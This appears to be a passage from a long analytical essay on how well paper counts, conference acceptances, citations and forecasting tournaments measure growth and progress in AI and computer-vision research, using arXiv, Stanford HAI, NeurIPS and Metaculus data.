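The 23-month doubling time comes from *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022). They counted the papers posted each month in four arXiv categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, neural and evolutionary computing, and the machine-learning section of statistics. Doubling every 23 months is growth of about 44% a year. Stanford HAI's count rose 2.5-fold in 11 years, but at 44% a year it would have risen more than fiftyfold.

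Much of the gap comes from which publications are counted. Preprint sites account for only about a quarter of the publications in Stanford HAI's 2024 count, and journals for about half. A preprint count also rises when researchers who used to publish only in journals or at conferences start posting their papers on arXiv as well. A 2.5-fold and a tenfold increase could therefore both describe the same field. For example, if the number of papers written grew 2.5-fold while the share posted as preprints rose from 15% to 60%, the preprint count would grow tenfold. Those shares are invented for illustration.

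The growth rate also depends on which subjects are counted. Between 2013 and 2019, when the machine-learning boom was well under way, arXiv's computer-science section as a whole took 3.3 years to double. Krenn and colleagues' categories were among its fastest-growing parts. Authors choose the category themselves, so machine-learning categories can also grow because authors start filing work there that they would once have filed elsewhere.

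Krenn and colleagues have some evidence of how the subject changed. They listed about 64,000 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 papers, and linked two concepts whenever both appeared in the same title or abstract. The concept with the most links was "decision tree" in 1994 and "logic program" in 2000. "Neural network" took first place in 2005, lost it, and regained it in 2015. Links also became more concentrated on a few concepts. Krenn and colleagues suggest this may be because a few methods such as deep learning came to dominate the field, or because researchers settled on more consistent terms.

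The last difference is the period, since Krenn and colleagues' data end in 2020. Their growth rate, a doubling every 23 months, can't have continued across AI as a whole. RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020) used a wider definition of AI, counting papers with any of five arXiv labels: artificial intelligence, computer vision, computation and language, machine learning, or robotics. There were between 10,000 and 12,000 such papers from July to September 2020. Doubling every 23 months would have multiplied that by six in five years, to at least 61,000 in the same quarter of 2025. But arXiv's entire computer-science section had only 38,456 papers in that quarter, including those cross-listed from other fields, so the wider AI count can hardly have doubled faster than every 31 months since 2020. The true doubling time is probably longer, because many computer-science papers have nothing to do with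 AI.

The eight-year figure is the better guide to the total amount of AI research because it includes far more of the places where researchers publish. The 23-month figure describes how quickly machine-learning preprints accumulated in the years before 2021. It is a poor estimate of current growth, and it excludes computer vision, which is not among Krenn and colleagues' four categories.

### How much of AI research is about vision?

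A Stanford HAI chart shows 118,490 computer-vision papers in 2024, which is 46% of that year's 257,890 AI publications. The accompanying text puts computer vision at 22.4% of AI research, second to machine learning at 37%, but that figure is not the share of AI papers that are about vision.

The two percentages have different denominators. Stanford HAI's topic classifier can give one paper several labels, and the ten topics in the chart have about 529,000 labels in total, roughly two per paper. Dividing 118,490 by 529,000 gives 22.4%. Machine learning's 37% is also a share of labels, and its share of papers is 76%.

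A field's share of papers can differ from its share of labels. If one paper is labelled "computer vision" and "machine learning" and a second is labelled only "machine learning", vision is a topic of half the papers but accounts for a third of the labels.

A share of labels is also a bad way to track vision research over time. If the classifier starts adding a "generative AI" label to papers that already have other labels, the total number of labels rises and vision's share falls, even if the number of vision papers stays the same.

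The 118,490 papers include some that vision researchers would not consider part of their field. *Authors and titles for August 2025* (2025) lists 2,905 entries under computer vision on arXiv, where authors choose the category. That may not be the full month, but even twice that number every month would come to only about 70,000 a year. Some of the difference is work that never appears on arXiv. The rest probably comes from the classifier, which can apply the vision label to medical or farming papers that use image classification as a tool.

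The text of the same chapter also gives journals' share of AI publications in 2024 as 62.8%, but the chart shows 124,000 journal papers, which is about 48%. The 23.8% given for conferences roughly matches its chart, so the journal figure looks like a mistake. Percentages like these are worth checking against the raw counts before quoting them.

### Conference submissions

NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026 each received around 20,000 submissions. NeurIPS accepted 24.52% of its main-track submissions, a rate its programme chairs describe as on par with previous years. When the acceptance rate is stable, the number of accepted papers grows as fast as the number of submissions, so a rise in accepted papers is not separate evidence of growth.

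Submission counts also depend on how often authors resubmit rejected papers. Suppose every submission has a 24.52% chance of acceptance, and authors send half of all rejected papers to another conference. Each manuscript is then submitted 1 / (1 − 0.7548 × 0.5) times on average, or about 1.6 times, so 100,000 submissions would represent only about 62,000 manuscripts. If authors began resubmitting three quarters of their rejected papers, the average would rise to 2.3, and conferences would eventually receive 43% more submissions from the same number of manuscripts. The chance of acceptance actually differs from paper to paper, and authors usually revise between attempts, so this calculation shows only how large the effect could be.

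The fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025) lists 5,290 accepted papers, 5,290 posters and 87 oral presentations. The papers chosen for talks presumably had posters too, so adding posters and talks would count those papers twice.

Conference attendance measures the size of the research community more directly, though not its output. According to Stanford HAI, 26,380 people attended NeurIPS in 2025, 11,040 attended ICLR, 9,380 CVPR (the main computer-vision conference) and 8,000 ICML. Together that is more than half of the roughly 101,000 attendees at all the conferences it tracks. The totals include online attendees, who are hard to count, and many conferences have recently switched between in-person, online and mixed formats, so some of the growth in attendance may be due to these changes.

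### Duplicates and revised totals

arXiv lets authors list a paper under a second subject as well as its main one. Its yearly pages report these cross-lists separately. In 2025, computer science had 15,395 cross-lists from other fields in addition to its 136,823 papers. Including cross-lists in both years changes the doubling time since 2013 only slightly, from 3.6 to 3.7 years. They cause more trouble when someone adds several subjects together. A statistics paper cross-listed to computer science would then count once under each.

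Double counting can also occur within computer science. A paper about training image classifiers can have both a machine-learning and a vision label, so adding up the category totals would count it twice. Under the RAND Forecasting Initiative's definition, a paper with at least one of the five labels counts once.

A catalogue also has to recognise when a preprint and a published paper are the same work, which is hard if the title changed in between. Stanford HAI's counts by type of venue add up to 263,890 for 2024, which is 6,000 more than the headline figure in its other chart. Double-counted papers could explain the gap, but so could a small difference in when or how Stanford HAI compiled the two charts. The gap is only about 2%, too small to have much effect on the eight-year doubling time.

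arXiv's totals for past years can change as well. An April 2024 copy of *Article statistics for 2019* lists 46,514 computer-science papers for that year, but by July 2026 the total had risen to 47,408. Late submissions can't explain the extra 894 papers. The first five months of the year gained 913 papers and the other seven lost 19, which suggests that arXiv recounted or reclassified part of its records. The revision changes the doubling time for 2013 to 2019 by less than a month, but an analyst who took the 2018 total from an old copy of the statistics and the 2019 total from a new one would count the revision as growth.

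Larger databases have the same weakness. The share of AI publications in OpenAlex with no known country jumped to 39.3% in 2024, probably because OpenAlex's records changed, according to Stanford HAI. Such changes could also affect how many papers OpenAlex includes. Stanford HAI switched to OpenAlex in 2025, and its earlier reports rely on other data. The 2013 and 2024 figures above come from the same edition, so they can be compared with each other, but not safely with figures from older editions.

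### Counting papers on adversarial examples

Nicholas Carlini, who re-tested many of the defences described earlier, kept "(A Complete) List of All Adversarial Example Papers". It had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda then began a continuation that updates weekly. By 1 September 2026, the group had found 2,806 more papers among those submitted to arXiv since 15 September 2025.

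Carlini's list was one researcher's view of which papers belonged to the subject. The Waseda group had no written definition, so they trained a classifier to imitate his list. For each paper, the classifier gives more weight to words that are common in that paper but rare in others. It combines these weights into a score from 0 to 100%, and the group's list includes every paper that scores at least 40%.

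In a test on papers left out of its training, the classifier had an AUC of 0.998, meaning it would score a random paper from Carlini's list above a random paper from outside it 99.8% of the time. It could still let in many irrelevant papers, because papers on adversarial examples are a tiny minority of what researchers post. If it sorted 137,000 papers a year, roughly the size of arXiv's computer-science section, and wrongly included 0.5% of the irrelevant ones, it would add nearly 700 papers to the list, about a quarter of the list's current length. The real error rate could be higher or lower than 0.5%, since AUC measures only how well the classifier ranks papers, not how many irrelevant ones score above 40%.

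The size of the list depends a lot on the cut-off. Of the 226 papers from August 2026, only 40 scored 90% or more. If the scores are probabilities, any paper scoring between 40% and 50% is more likely than not to be off-topic.

Some of the August titles are far from image classification. One paper is about detecting attacks on web databases, and another about recognising machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. Many others deal with jailbreaks, which bypass language models' safety rules, or with backdoors planted during training. These are real security topics, but progress on them would not raise a model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

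The two lists add up to 16,503 papers, but this total combines two selection methods, Carlini's own choices and the classifier's scores. Their selections may differ most on new topics, since the classifier was trained on papers written before September 2025. There may also be a small gap or overlap in mid-September, depending on when Carlini's list stopped.

It is also hard to tell from these lists whether the subject is still growing. Waseda's total amounts to about 2,900 papers a year. In 2021 or later, RobustBench's organisers put the total at more than 3,000 papers. If that figure was current, researchers added over 2,000 a year on average between then and September 2025. By this rough comparison, yearly output on adversarial examples has grown modestly at most, while arXiv's computer-science total was doubling in about three years. The lists' different selection rules could easily account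 for the apparent increase or hide a larger one.

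## What can a paper count show, and what does it miss?

Paper counts show well where researchers are putting their attention, but they show little about what those researchers found. Language models have recently made the counts a less reliable measure of how much work went into the papers, too.

Counting papers takes little effort, anyone can repeat the count, and it can go back decades. It also gives the right growth rate even if the database misses a steady share of papers, such as a fifth every year. Stanford HAI found that AI made up 40.9% of computer-science publications in OpenAlex in 2024, and that about 34,000 papers that year dealt with generative AI. The count also gives a rough picture of who does the research. Among publications with a known affiliation, universities produced 68.1% in 2024, government institutions 12.4% and companies 11.5%.

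Rising submission counts show that people are entering a field. NeurIPS received 1,678 papers in 2014 (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*) and 9,122 in 2021 (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). More frequent resubmission of rejected papers could hardly explain a fivefold rise.

Stanford HAI itself cautions that "publication volume is not a measure of research quality". Tramèr and colleagues refuted thirteen defence papers. Those papers and the refutation add fourteen to the publication count, although most of the defences added no robustness.

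### Papers as a target

Fire and Guestrin, in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2018), reasoned that if Goodhart's law strongly influences academia, researchers and journals should visibly over-optimise their own measures. They compared this to New York police manipulating crime reports to improve crime statistics. In records of more than 120 million papers, they found longer author lists, shorter papers, longer reference lists and more self-citation.

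Longer author lists inflate personal publication counts more than they inflate the field's total. If five people write one paper each and all five put their names on every paper, their personal counts add up to 25, but the field has only five papers. Splitting the same results into more, shorter papers does raise the field's total.

These trends fit Goodhart's law but don't prove it. Author lists also grow when projects need more people, and reference lists grow when there is more to cite. The evidence that the amount of work a paper represents has changed is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of why.

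### Language models and the cost of writing

A growing count indicates growing effort only if each paper takes about as much work as before. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers' output changed after they began writing with language models. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (a biology server) and SSRN (mainly social science and law).

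To detect machine-assisted writing, Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choice with that of the human originals. They counted an author as an "adopter" from the date of the first paper whose abstract looked machine-assisted. They then compared adopters' output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who showed no sign of using the tools.

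Adoption was associated with a 36.2% increase in output on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The researchers excluded the core AI subfields to keep the AI boom from distorting the result, so these figures are not estimates for deep learning.

Part of the increase may be research that would otherwise not have been written up. On arXiv, output rose by 43.0% among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 23.7% among authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. If the difficulty of writing in English had limited how much the first group published, the older counts understated how much research they did, and some of the new papers make up for that undercount.

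The exact percentages are uncertain. Kusumegi and colleagues could detect adoption only when an author posted a paper, so someone having a productive year had more chances to be flagged, which could make it look as if the tool had caused the productivity. They acknowledge this problem and don't claim to have shown cause and effect. The increase did appear under different detection methods and thresholds. It also predates the far more capable models of 2025 and 2026, which can do much more of the work than editing an abstract.

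The same researchers tested whether polished prose still indicates good research. They measured complexity with the Flesch score, which depends on sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether each preprint posted since 2023 had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Preprints with more complex prose were more likely to have done so if they had no signs of machine assistance, but less likely if they were machine-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

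The result relies on two crude measures, publication within about a year for a paper's quality and the Flesch score for its prose. But it indicates that weak papers now often look polished, which makes it harder to correct a paper count by removing the papers that look careless.

### How arXiv's rules change its totals

arXiv has tightened its rules several times over the past year or so. The arXiv notice *Attention Authors* (2025) announced the earliest change below, and Gault (2026), a reporter at 404 Media, describes the later ones.

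| Date | Change | Likely effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer-science review articles and position papers must pass peer review first | Fewer or later papers, in computer science only |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an existing author; an academic email address is no longer enough | Fewer papers from newcomers |
| May 2026 | One-year ban for authors who leave unchecked language-model output in a paper | Some papers disappear, others appear only after peer review |
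| October 2026 | Each submitter may send two papers a month and have three active at once | Fewer papers from the most prolific submitters |

According to the announcement quoted by FlowingData (2026), the ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or comments the model left in the text. After the ban, an author may have to get papers accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this requirement usually lapses after three papers. The research-integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) approved of the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

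arXiv introduced the October cap because of the volume of submissions. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of the cap, Boboris (2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total roughly doubled over the first eight years and roughly doubled again in the next two. The number of researchers is very unlikely to have doubled between 2024 and 2026, and Boboris reports that submissions per author have risen sharply at open repositories generally.

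Some of the new papers contain little new research. According to Gault, arXiv has received more "thin" papers of narrow scope and more "salami" papers, which split one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting a large number of low-quality papers. If so, the increase in papers reflects the behavior of a minority of authors more than the field's rate of progress.

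Submissions grew most sharply in arXiv's artificial-intelligence category, where they rose more than sixfold in two years, as Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, notes. Gault can't be right in giving the sixfold figure for computer science as a whole. The computer-science section received 8,432 papers in January 2025, and six times that would be about 50,600, more than arXiv received in all subjects in September 2026.

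A preprint server received another record number of submissions, 42,152, in October, the first month of its cap of two papers a month per author, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was only 4% more than in September, and October is often a busy month, so the total might have been higher without the cap. However, the cap doesn't affect most researchers.

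Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. This is correct as a point about measurement, though it is debatable as an argument against the cap, because moderators have to cope somehow and the September submissions alone produced almost 9,000 support tickets. If arXiv's totals level off in 2027, the cap will be one possible reason, so the slowdown would not by itself show a decline in research.

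### How much does acceptance add?

Counting only papers accepted by a leading conference excludes much of the weakest work, but it also makes the count depend on the judgement of the few reviewers who read each paper. NeurIPS has twice measured how reliable that judgement is.

In 2014, programme chairs Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with a larger number of randomly chosen papers. They gave each paper two independent sets of reviewers and did not tell the reviewers about the duplication. The authors knew and answered each set of reviews separately. The conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it and nobody found a fatal flaw.

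| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | about 49% | 50.6% |

About half of the accepted papers would have been different with a different committee. In 2021, two committees judging the same papers disagreed only about a third less often than they would have if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate.

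The 23.0% figure slightly understates disagreement, because it counts as agreement the 118 papers, out of 882, that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Leaving them out raises the disagreement rate to 26.6%. But many of the disputed papers were borderline. If a narrow acceptance and a narrow rejection count as agreement, disagreement falls to 16.0%.

A stricter conference would have made more arbitrary choices. Of the papers that both committees reviewed, one committee picked 29 for talks or other special recognition and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

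Review luck distorts small counts proportionally more than large ones. If a paper has a probability p of being accepted by any one committee, two committees disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). Luck adds a variance of p(1 − p) per paper to the number of acceptances, which is half the disagreement rate, or 0.115. A laboratory that submits ten typical papers can expect 2.3 acceptances, give or take about 1.1 (the square root of 10 × 0.115) from luck alone. A country that submits 1,000 can expect 227, give or take about 11. Acceptance counts are therefore a bad way to compare two laboratories in a single year, but the luck mostly averages out for large groups.

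Averaging doesn't make the reviewers right, though. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. Seven years after the 2014 conference, they looked up the citations of 414 accepted papers and found essentially no correlation with the reviewers' scores (0.05, with a standard error of about the same size). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. Some of the difference may arise because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

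### Research that companies don't publish

Paper counts also miss whatever researchers keep to themselves. Stanford HAI lists the 100 most-cited AI papers from each year. Companies produced 17 of them in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only six in 2024. Yet companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, and universities produced one. (Epoch AI, a research organisation, chooses the notable models by hand, for reasons such as record performance, historical importance or high citation rates.)

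The obvious explanation is that companies now publish less of their most important work. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as parameter counts and dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without training code.

But the drop from 17 to six overstates the change. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 papers from 2024, so Stanford HAI must have left at least one of them out of the six it credits to industry, presumably because Google wrote it with a university. The 2024 list is also more likely to change than the 2021 list, because its papers have had less time to collect citations.

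Even with those reservations, any paper count badly underrepresents industry, which accounts for 11.5% of publications and more than 90% of notable models. If a company solves a vision problem and puts the solution straight into a product, the count doesn't change.

### Do citations repair the count?

Weighting papers by citations adds information that a plain count misses. The United States produced about 7.3% of AI publications in 2024 but received 12.6% of the citations, while China produced 17.8% and received 20.6%. American papers were cited more often per paper than Chinese ones. These percentages are rough because nearly two fifths of the publications had no known country.

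Citations take years to accumulate, so we can't yet use them to judge whether last year's research was good. Cortes and Lawrence waited seven years before judging the papers from 2014, and in deep learning that is long enough for a method to become standard and then obsolete.

Researchers also cite papers for different reasons. Those who test a model on CIFAR-10 normally cite Krizhevsky's description of the dataset, and those who run AutoAttack cite Croce and Hein. Such citations are a fair sign that a tool is useful, but they don't mean that the citing paper builds on a finding. Tramèr and colleagues had to cite the thirteen defences to explain how they broke them, and each of those citations still adds to a defence's total.

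Writing tools are changing citation habits too. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted language models cited documents that were about 0.38 years newer on average and were 11.9% more likely to cite books. Researchers may well be reading more widely, but the change means that citation counts from before and after 2023 partly reflect different ways of finding literature.

### Crowded fields

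As a field grows, researchers may be less likely to notice a new paper. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they compared the number of papers with two main measures. One was the Gini coefficient of citations, which is zero when every paper gets an equal share and close to one when a few papers get nearly all of them. The other was how closely the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers matched the ranking in the adjacent year.

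In years when a subject produced more papers, citations were more concentrated and the most-cited papers tended to stay the same. New papers in large fields rarely became highly cited, and those that did rarely gained attention gradually. Chu and Evans suggest that progress in such fields may be slow because researchers who can't keep up with new papers fall back on the ones everybody already knows.

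However, fields also get older as they grow. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplement that a young field may try many approaches, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it, and that their analysis can't rule this out. Deep learning fits that account rather well. Neural networks replaced a mixture of other methods, and much of the growth in papers came afterwards.

The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) calls the hypothesis "very plausible" but makes an exception for tools that individuals or small laboratories can easily test, citing deep learning as one example. AlexNet didn't need years of persuasion, because anyone could see its ImageNet score. Crowding therefore probably hinders a vision method that raises a well-known score less than it hinders an idea whose value no benchmark measures.

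Individual success can also grow while a field narrows. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues mapped papers so that similar topics lay close together, then used the "diameter" of a sample of papers to measure its breadth. Scientists who adopted AI in their research published more and got more attention. A paper count would record the extra output but miss that the AI-based papers covered a narrower range of topics and led to less follow-on work.

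### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Some researchers have tried to get more out of citations by looking at what else the citing papers cite. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, applied a measure called the CD index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. For a given paper, it is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A paper's index is (F − B) / (F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only the older work, the index is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. A score near 1 suggests that the paper made its predecessors unnecessary, and a score near −1 suggests that it built on them. Park and colleagues found that the average index for papers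 fell by more than 90% in every broad field between 1945 and 2010, counting citations from the first five years after publication.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. If a database has no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Missing references are more common in older records, which makes old papers look more disruptive than they were. Holst and colleagues found that most of the decline disappeared when they removed papers without recorded references. Park and colleagues replied that a substantial decline remains even with the same exclusions. Disruptiveness may still have declined, but the original figure of more than 90% is unreliable.

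The index has another weakness in a field organised around benchmarks. The AlexNet paper cites the ImageNet dataset, and so do many of the papers that cite AlexNet. Each of these papers counts towards B and lowers AlexNet's score, even though AlexNet displaced most of the methods that had competed on ImageNet before it.

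## What happened when forecasters predicted both scores and paper counts?

In two tournaments that began around 2021, forecasters mostly underestimated how much benchmark scores would rise and overestimated how many papers researchers would post. But robust accuracy rose more slowly than forecast. These errors depend as much on what the forecasters expected as on what happened, so they are weak evidence about how papers, scores and safety are related.

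### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021, the Berkeley machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best score any model would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many school and university subjects. The other two were Something Something v2, which tests whether a model can recognise the action in a short video clip, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

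Steinhardt scored the 2022 forecasts himself. The August 2024 essay *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* compared the contest's forecasts for June 2024 with the records at that time.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Forecast for June 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 32% | 87.9% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 68% | 90.0% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 83% | 77.5% |
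| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | 81% | 73.7% |

In 2022, robust accuracy was the only one of the four benchmark results to fall short of its forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that models' capabilities were improving quickly while their safety was improving slowly.

### Did safety fall behind capability?

The 2022 results alone can't support that much. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for each score, and the robust-accuracy result fell inside the range to which they had assigned 90% probability, while the MATH and MMLU results fell outside the equivalent ranges. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions, so the forecasters probably looked more certain than they were. With wider distributions, the shortfall in robust accuracy would have been even less surprising.

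Timing also made a large difference. The MATH result came from Minerva, a language model announced on the day the forecasts came due. The previous best score was about 7%. If the deadline had been a day earlier, on 29 June, MATH would also have fallen short of its forecast, and robustness would not have stood out.

The prizes were small, roughly $80 per participant for each benchmark over all four years, so some people may not have tried very hard. But low effort and awkward software don't explain the surprise on MATH. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to predict the 2026 MATH score, with no limit on the width of the distribution. In 2022, Minerva's score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

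Robust accuracy fell short of the forecast by only a few points, but the record had probably not moved at all since the forecast was made, because the 66.6% belonged to a model that Rebuffi's team had published in 2021. No model on RobustBench reached the 70.4% forecast for June 2022 until 2023, when the record rose to 70.69%.

By June 2024, robust accuracy was 7.3 points short of its forecast, nearly twice the 2022 shortfall. The forecasters had expected a gain of about 14 points in three years, but developers achieved about seven, or between two and three a year. The forecast of 81% had some basis in the earlier record. Robust accuracy had risen by six or seven points a year between 2017 and 2020, and the forecast allowed for a slowdown to about five.

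The leaderboard record was still 73.71% in June 2025. Forecasters rarely predict that a record will go down, so their forecast for 2025 was presumably no lower than the 81% they gave for 2024. If so, it was at least six points too high, even compared with the 74.97% that Wu and colleagues reported but RobustBench did not list.

The forecasters were too optimistic about robust accuracy, which is clearer from the later years than from 2022. But the 2024 results don't support Steinhardt's contrast between capability and safety. Something Something v2 measures an ordinary capability, and the score on it was 5.5 points below the forecast. Scores on the two text benchmarks beat their forecasts by more than 20 points, while scores on both vision benchmarks fell short. (The MATH score came from a language model inside a larger program, which the contest's rules might not have allowed, but an eligible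 model had already reached 69.6% in 2023.) With only four benchmarks, a split between language and vision fits the results at least as well as one between capability and safety.

The 2024 essay suggests two possible reasons for the video result. Researchers shifted their focus from image and video classification to language models in 2022, which may have left video recognition with fewer resources than forecasters had assumed. It's also possible that nobody had run the strongest general models on this test. On robustness, the essay argues that attacks designed to find a model's mistakes will keep finding some, even if the model improves at everything people use it for.

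Steinhardt's own 2023 review covered only MATH and MMLU, so he didn't return to the comparison with robustness. A broader claim about safety would also need more than one safety measure. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 measures how well models classify very small images that have been slightly altered. A slow rise in it is little evidence of whether developers are getting better at, for example, stopping chatbots from giving dangerous instructions.

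### How a distribution reveals bias

Hypermind's contest had no questions about the number of papers, but a larger tournament run by the forecasting website Metaculus did. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, commissioned the tournament, and forecasters competed for prize money. Its questions covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, economic indicators and the number of preprints on arXiv. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

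Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, interpretability or explainability will be published* (2021) covered the two years to February 2023. The 31 forecasters' combined distribution had a median of 1,464 preprints, with half of its probability between 1,184 and 1,763. The actual count was 1,211. The forecasters had given about a 27% chance to a result that low or lower.

A single result at this position isn't evidence of bias, since a good forecaster should see one that low about one time in four. Over many results, though, if forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly, a tenth will fall in the lowest tenth of their distributions, half will fall below the median, and the average position will be close to 50%. An average well above 50% means they expected too little, and one well below it means they expected too much. Prieto reversed the scale for measures where lower is better.

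Prieto used Metaculus's own weighted forecast, which differs a little from the plain community forecast. For the question about safety preprints, that forecast had a median of 1,433, and the actual count fell at its 23rd percentile.

He found no evidence of bias across all 69 questions taken together, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The positions in his published data average 63% for the 32 benchmark questions, 37% for ten economic questions, 24% for ten computing questions and 23% for 17 paper counts. The forecasters therefore underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated nearly everything else, although the average for the economic questions was too close to 50% to show a clear bias.

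The overestimate of paper counts is the better supported of the two main findings. If each question is treated as independent evidence, the 95% confidence interval for the average position is about 13% to 32% for paper counts and about 52% to 74% for benchmarks. The benchmark interval only just excludes 50%. But the questions aren't independent, because the 17 paper counts cover only six subjects, mostly over overlapping periods, and many benchmark questions are about the same test at different dates.

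### Vision scores and vision papers

Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores mainly in vision. The 19 vision questions have an average position of 73%, compared with 57% for the 11 language questions. (The other two benchmark questions were about the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where nobody beat the record.) In the Hypermind contest, by contrast, language models produced the big surprises. The difference may be because the Metaculus questions used older language tests, such as predicting the next word of a text, and nearly all came due before GPT-4 existed.

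The size of the bias also depended on how far ahead the forecasters were looking.

| Questions due | Average position, vision scores | Average position, paper counts in all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 86% | 34% |
| January 2022 | 73% | 20% |
| February 2023 | 58% | 13% |

Each average rests on only five to seven questions, but the forecasters were badly wrong about vision scores a few months ahead and nearly right two years ahead. Prieto's notes on individual questions suggest that the short-range errors arose because forecasters tended to bet on no change when a deadline approached without a new record, and then somebody published an ordinary improvement.

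Forecasts for COCO, a benchmark for finding objects in photographs, show that a result can be very surprising even when the forecasting error is small. For June 2021, forecasters put half their probability between 57.3 and 57.6 points. A new model appeared about a month after the question closed, and the record on the deadline was 58.7. This result was at the 97th percentile of the forecast, although it was only 1.3 points above the median. The forecasters had been far too certain, but they had not missed a major advance in computer vision.

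Forecasters made larger errors on paper counts than on scores. In Metaculus' *How many Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition e-prints will be published* (2021), the community's median forecast for the year to January 2022 was about 19,600, and the actual count was about 17,200. For the two years to February 2023, the weighted forecast was 44,676, which was 20% too high. The actual count was 37,123, at the 4th percentile of the forecast distribution.

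Vision researchers were still posting more papers every year, and the one-year and two-year counts imply an increase of roughly 15% from 2021 to 2022. Forecasters had expected the faster growth of earlier years to continue, as Prieto noted about a similar question on language research. The tournament also fell mostly within a period of slow growth for arXiv's computer-science section, which lasted from 2019 to 2022 before growth picked up again. The same forecast made in 2022 for the following three years might well have been right.

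### Prieto's caveats and a reply from Metaculus

Prieto said the results fitted a picture in which AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined benchmarks, while the attention it gets and its effects in the world lag behind. He then listed several problems with that picture. Some of the other measures had little to do with AI progress, including a number of questions about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of preprints over six months may depend more on when conferences fall than on how fast a field is growing. Most of the questions came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, or very soon after.

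Conference timing is a good reason to distrust the six-month counts, but it doesn't explain the overall bias. A full year includes each annual conference's deadline once, so timing should matter much less for questions covering longer periods. Yet forecasters overestimated the most on those questions.

In a comment on a copy of the article, Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, asked Prieto how likely the different biases were to be a statistical artefact, and whether he would expect forecasters to underestimate benchmarks again on a similar number of new questions. Prieto was about 80% confident that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress so far. He didn't assume that they would keep doing so, because they might have learned from the experience, as he had. He considered the evidence for the other categories much weaker, because they had fewer questions and some had special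 circumstances. For example, the worst errors about computing came from a temporary jump in the price of graphics chips.

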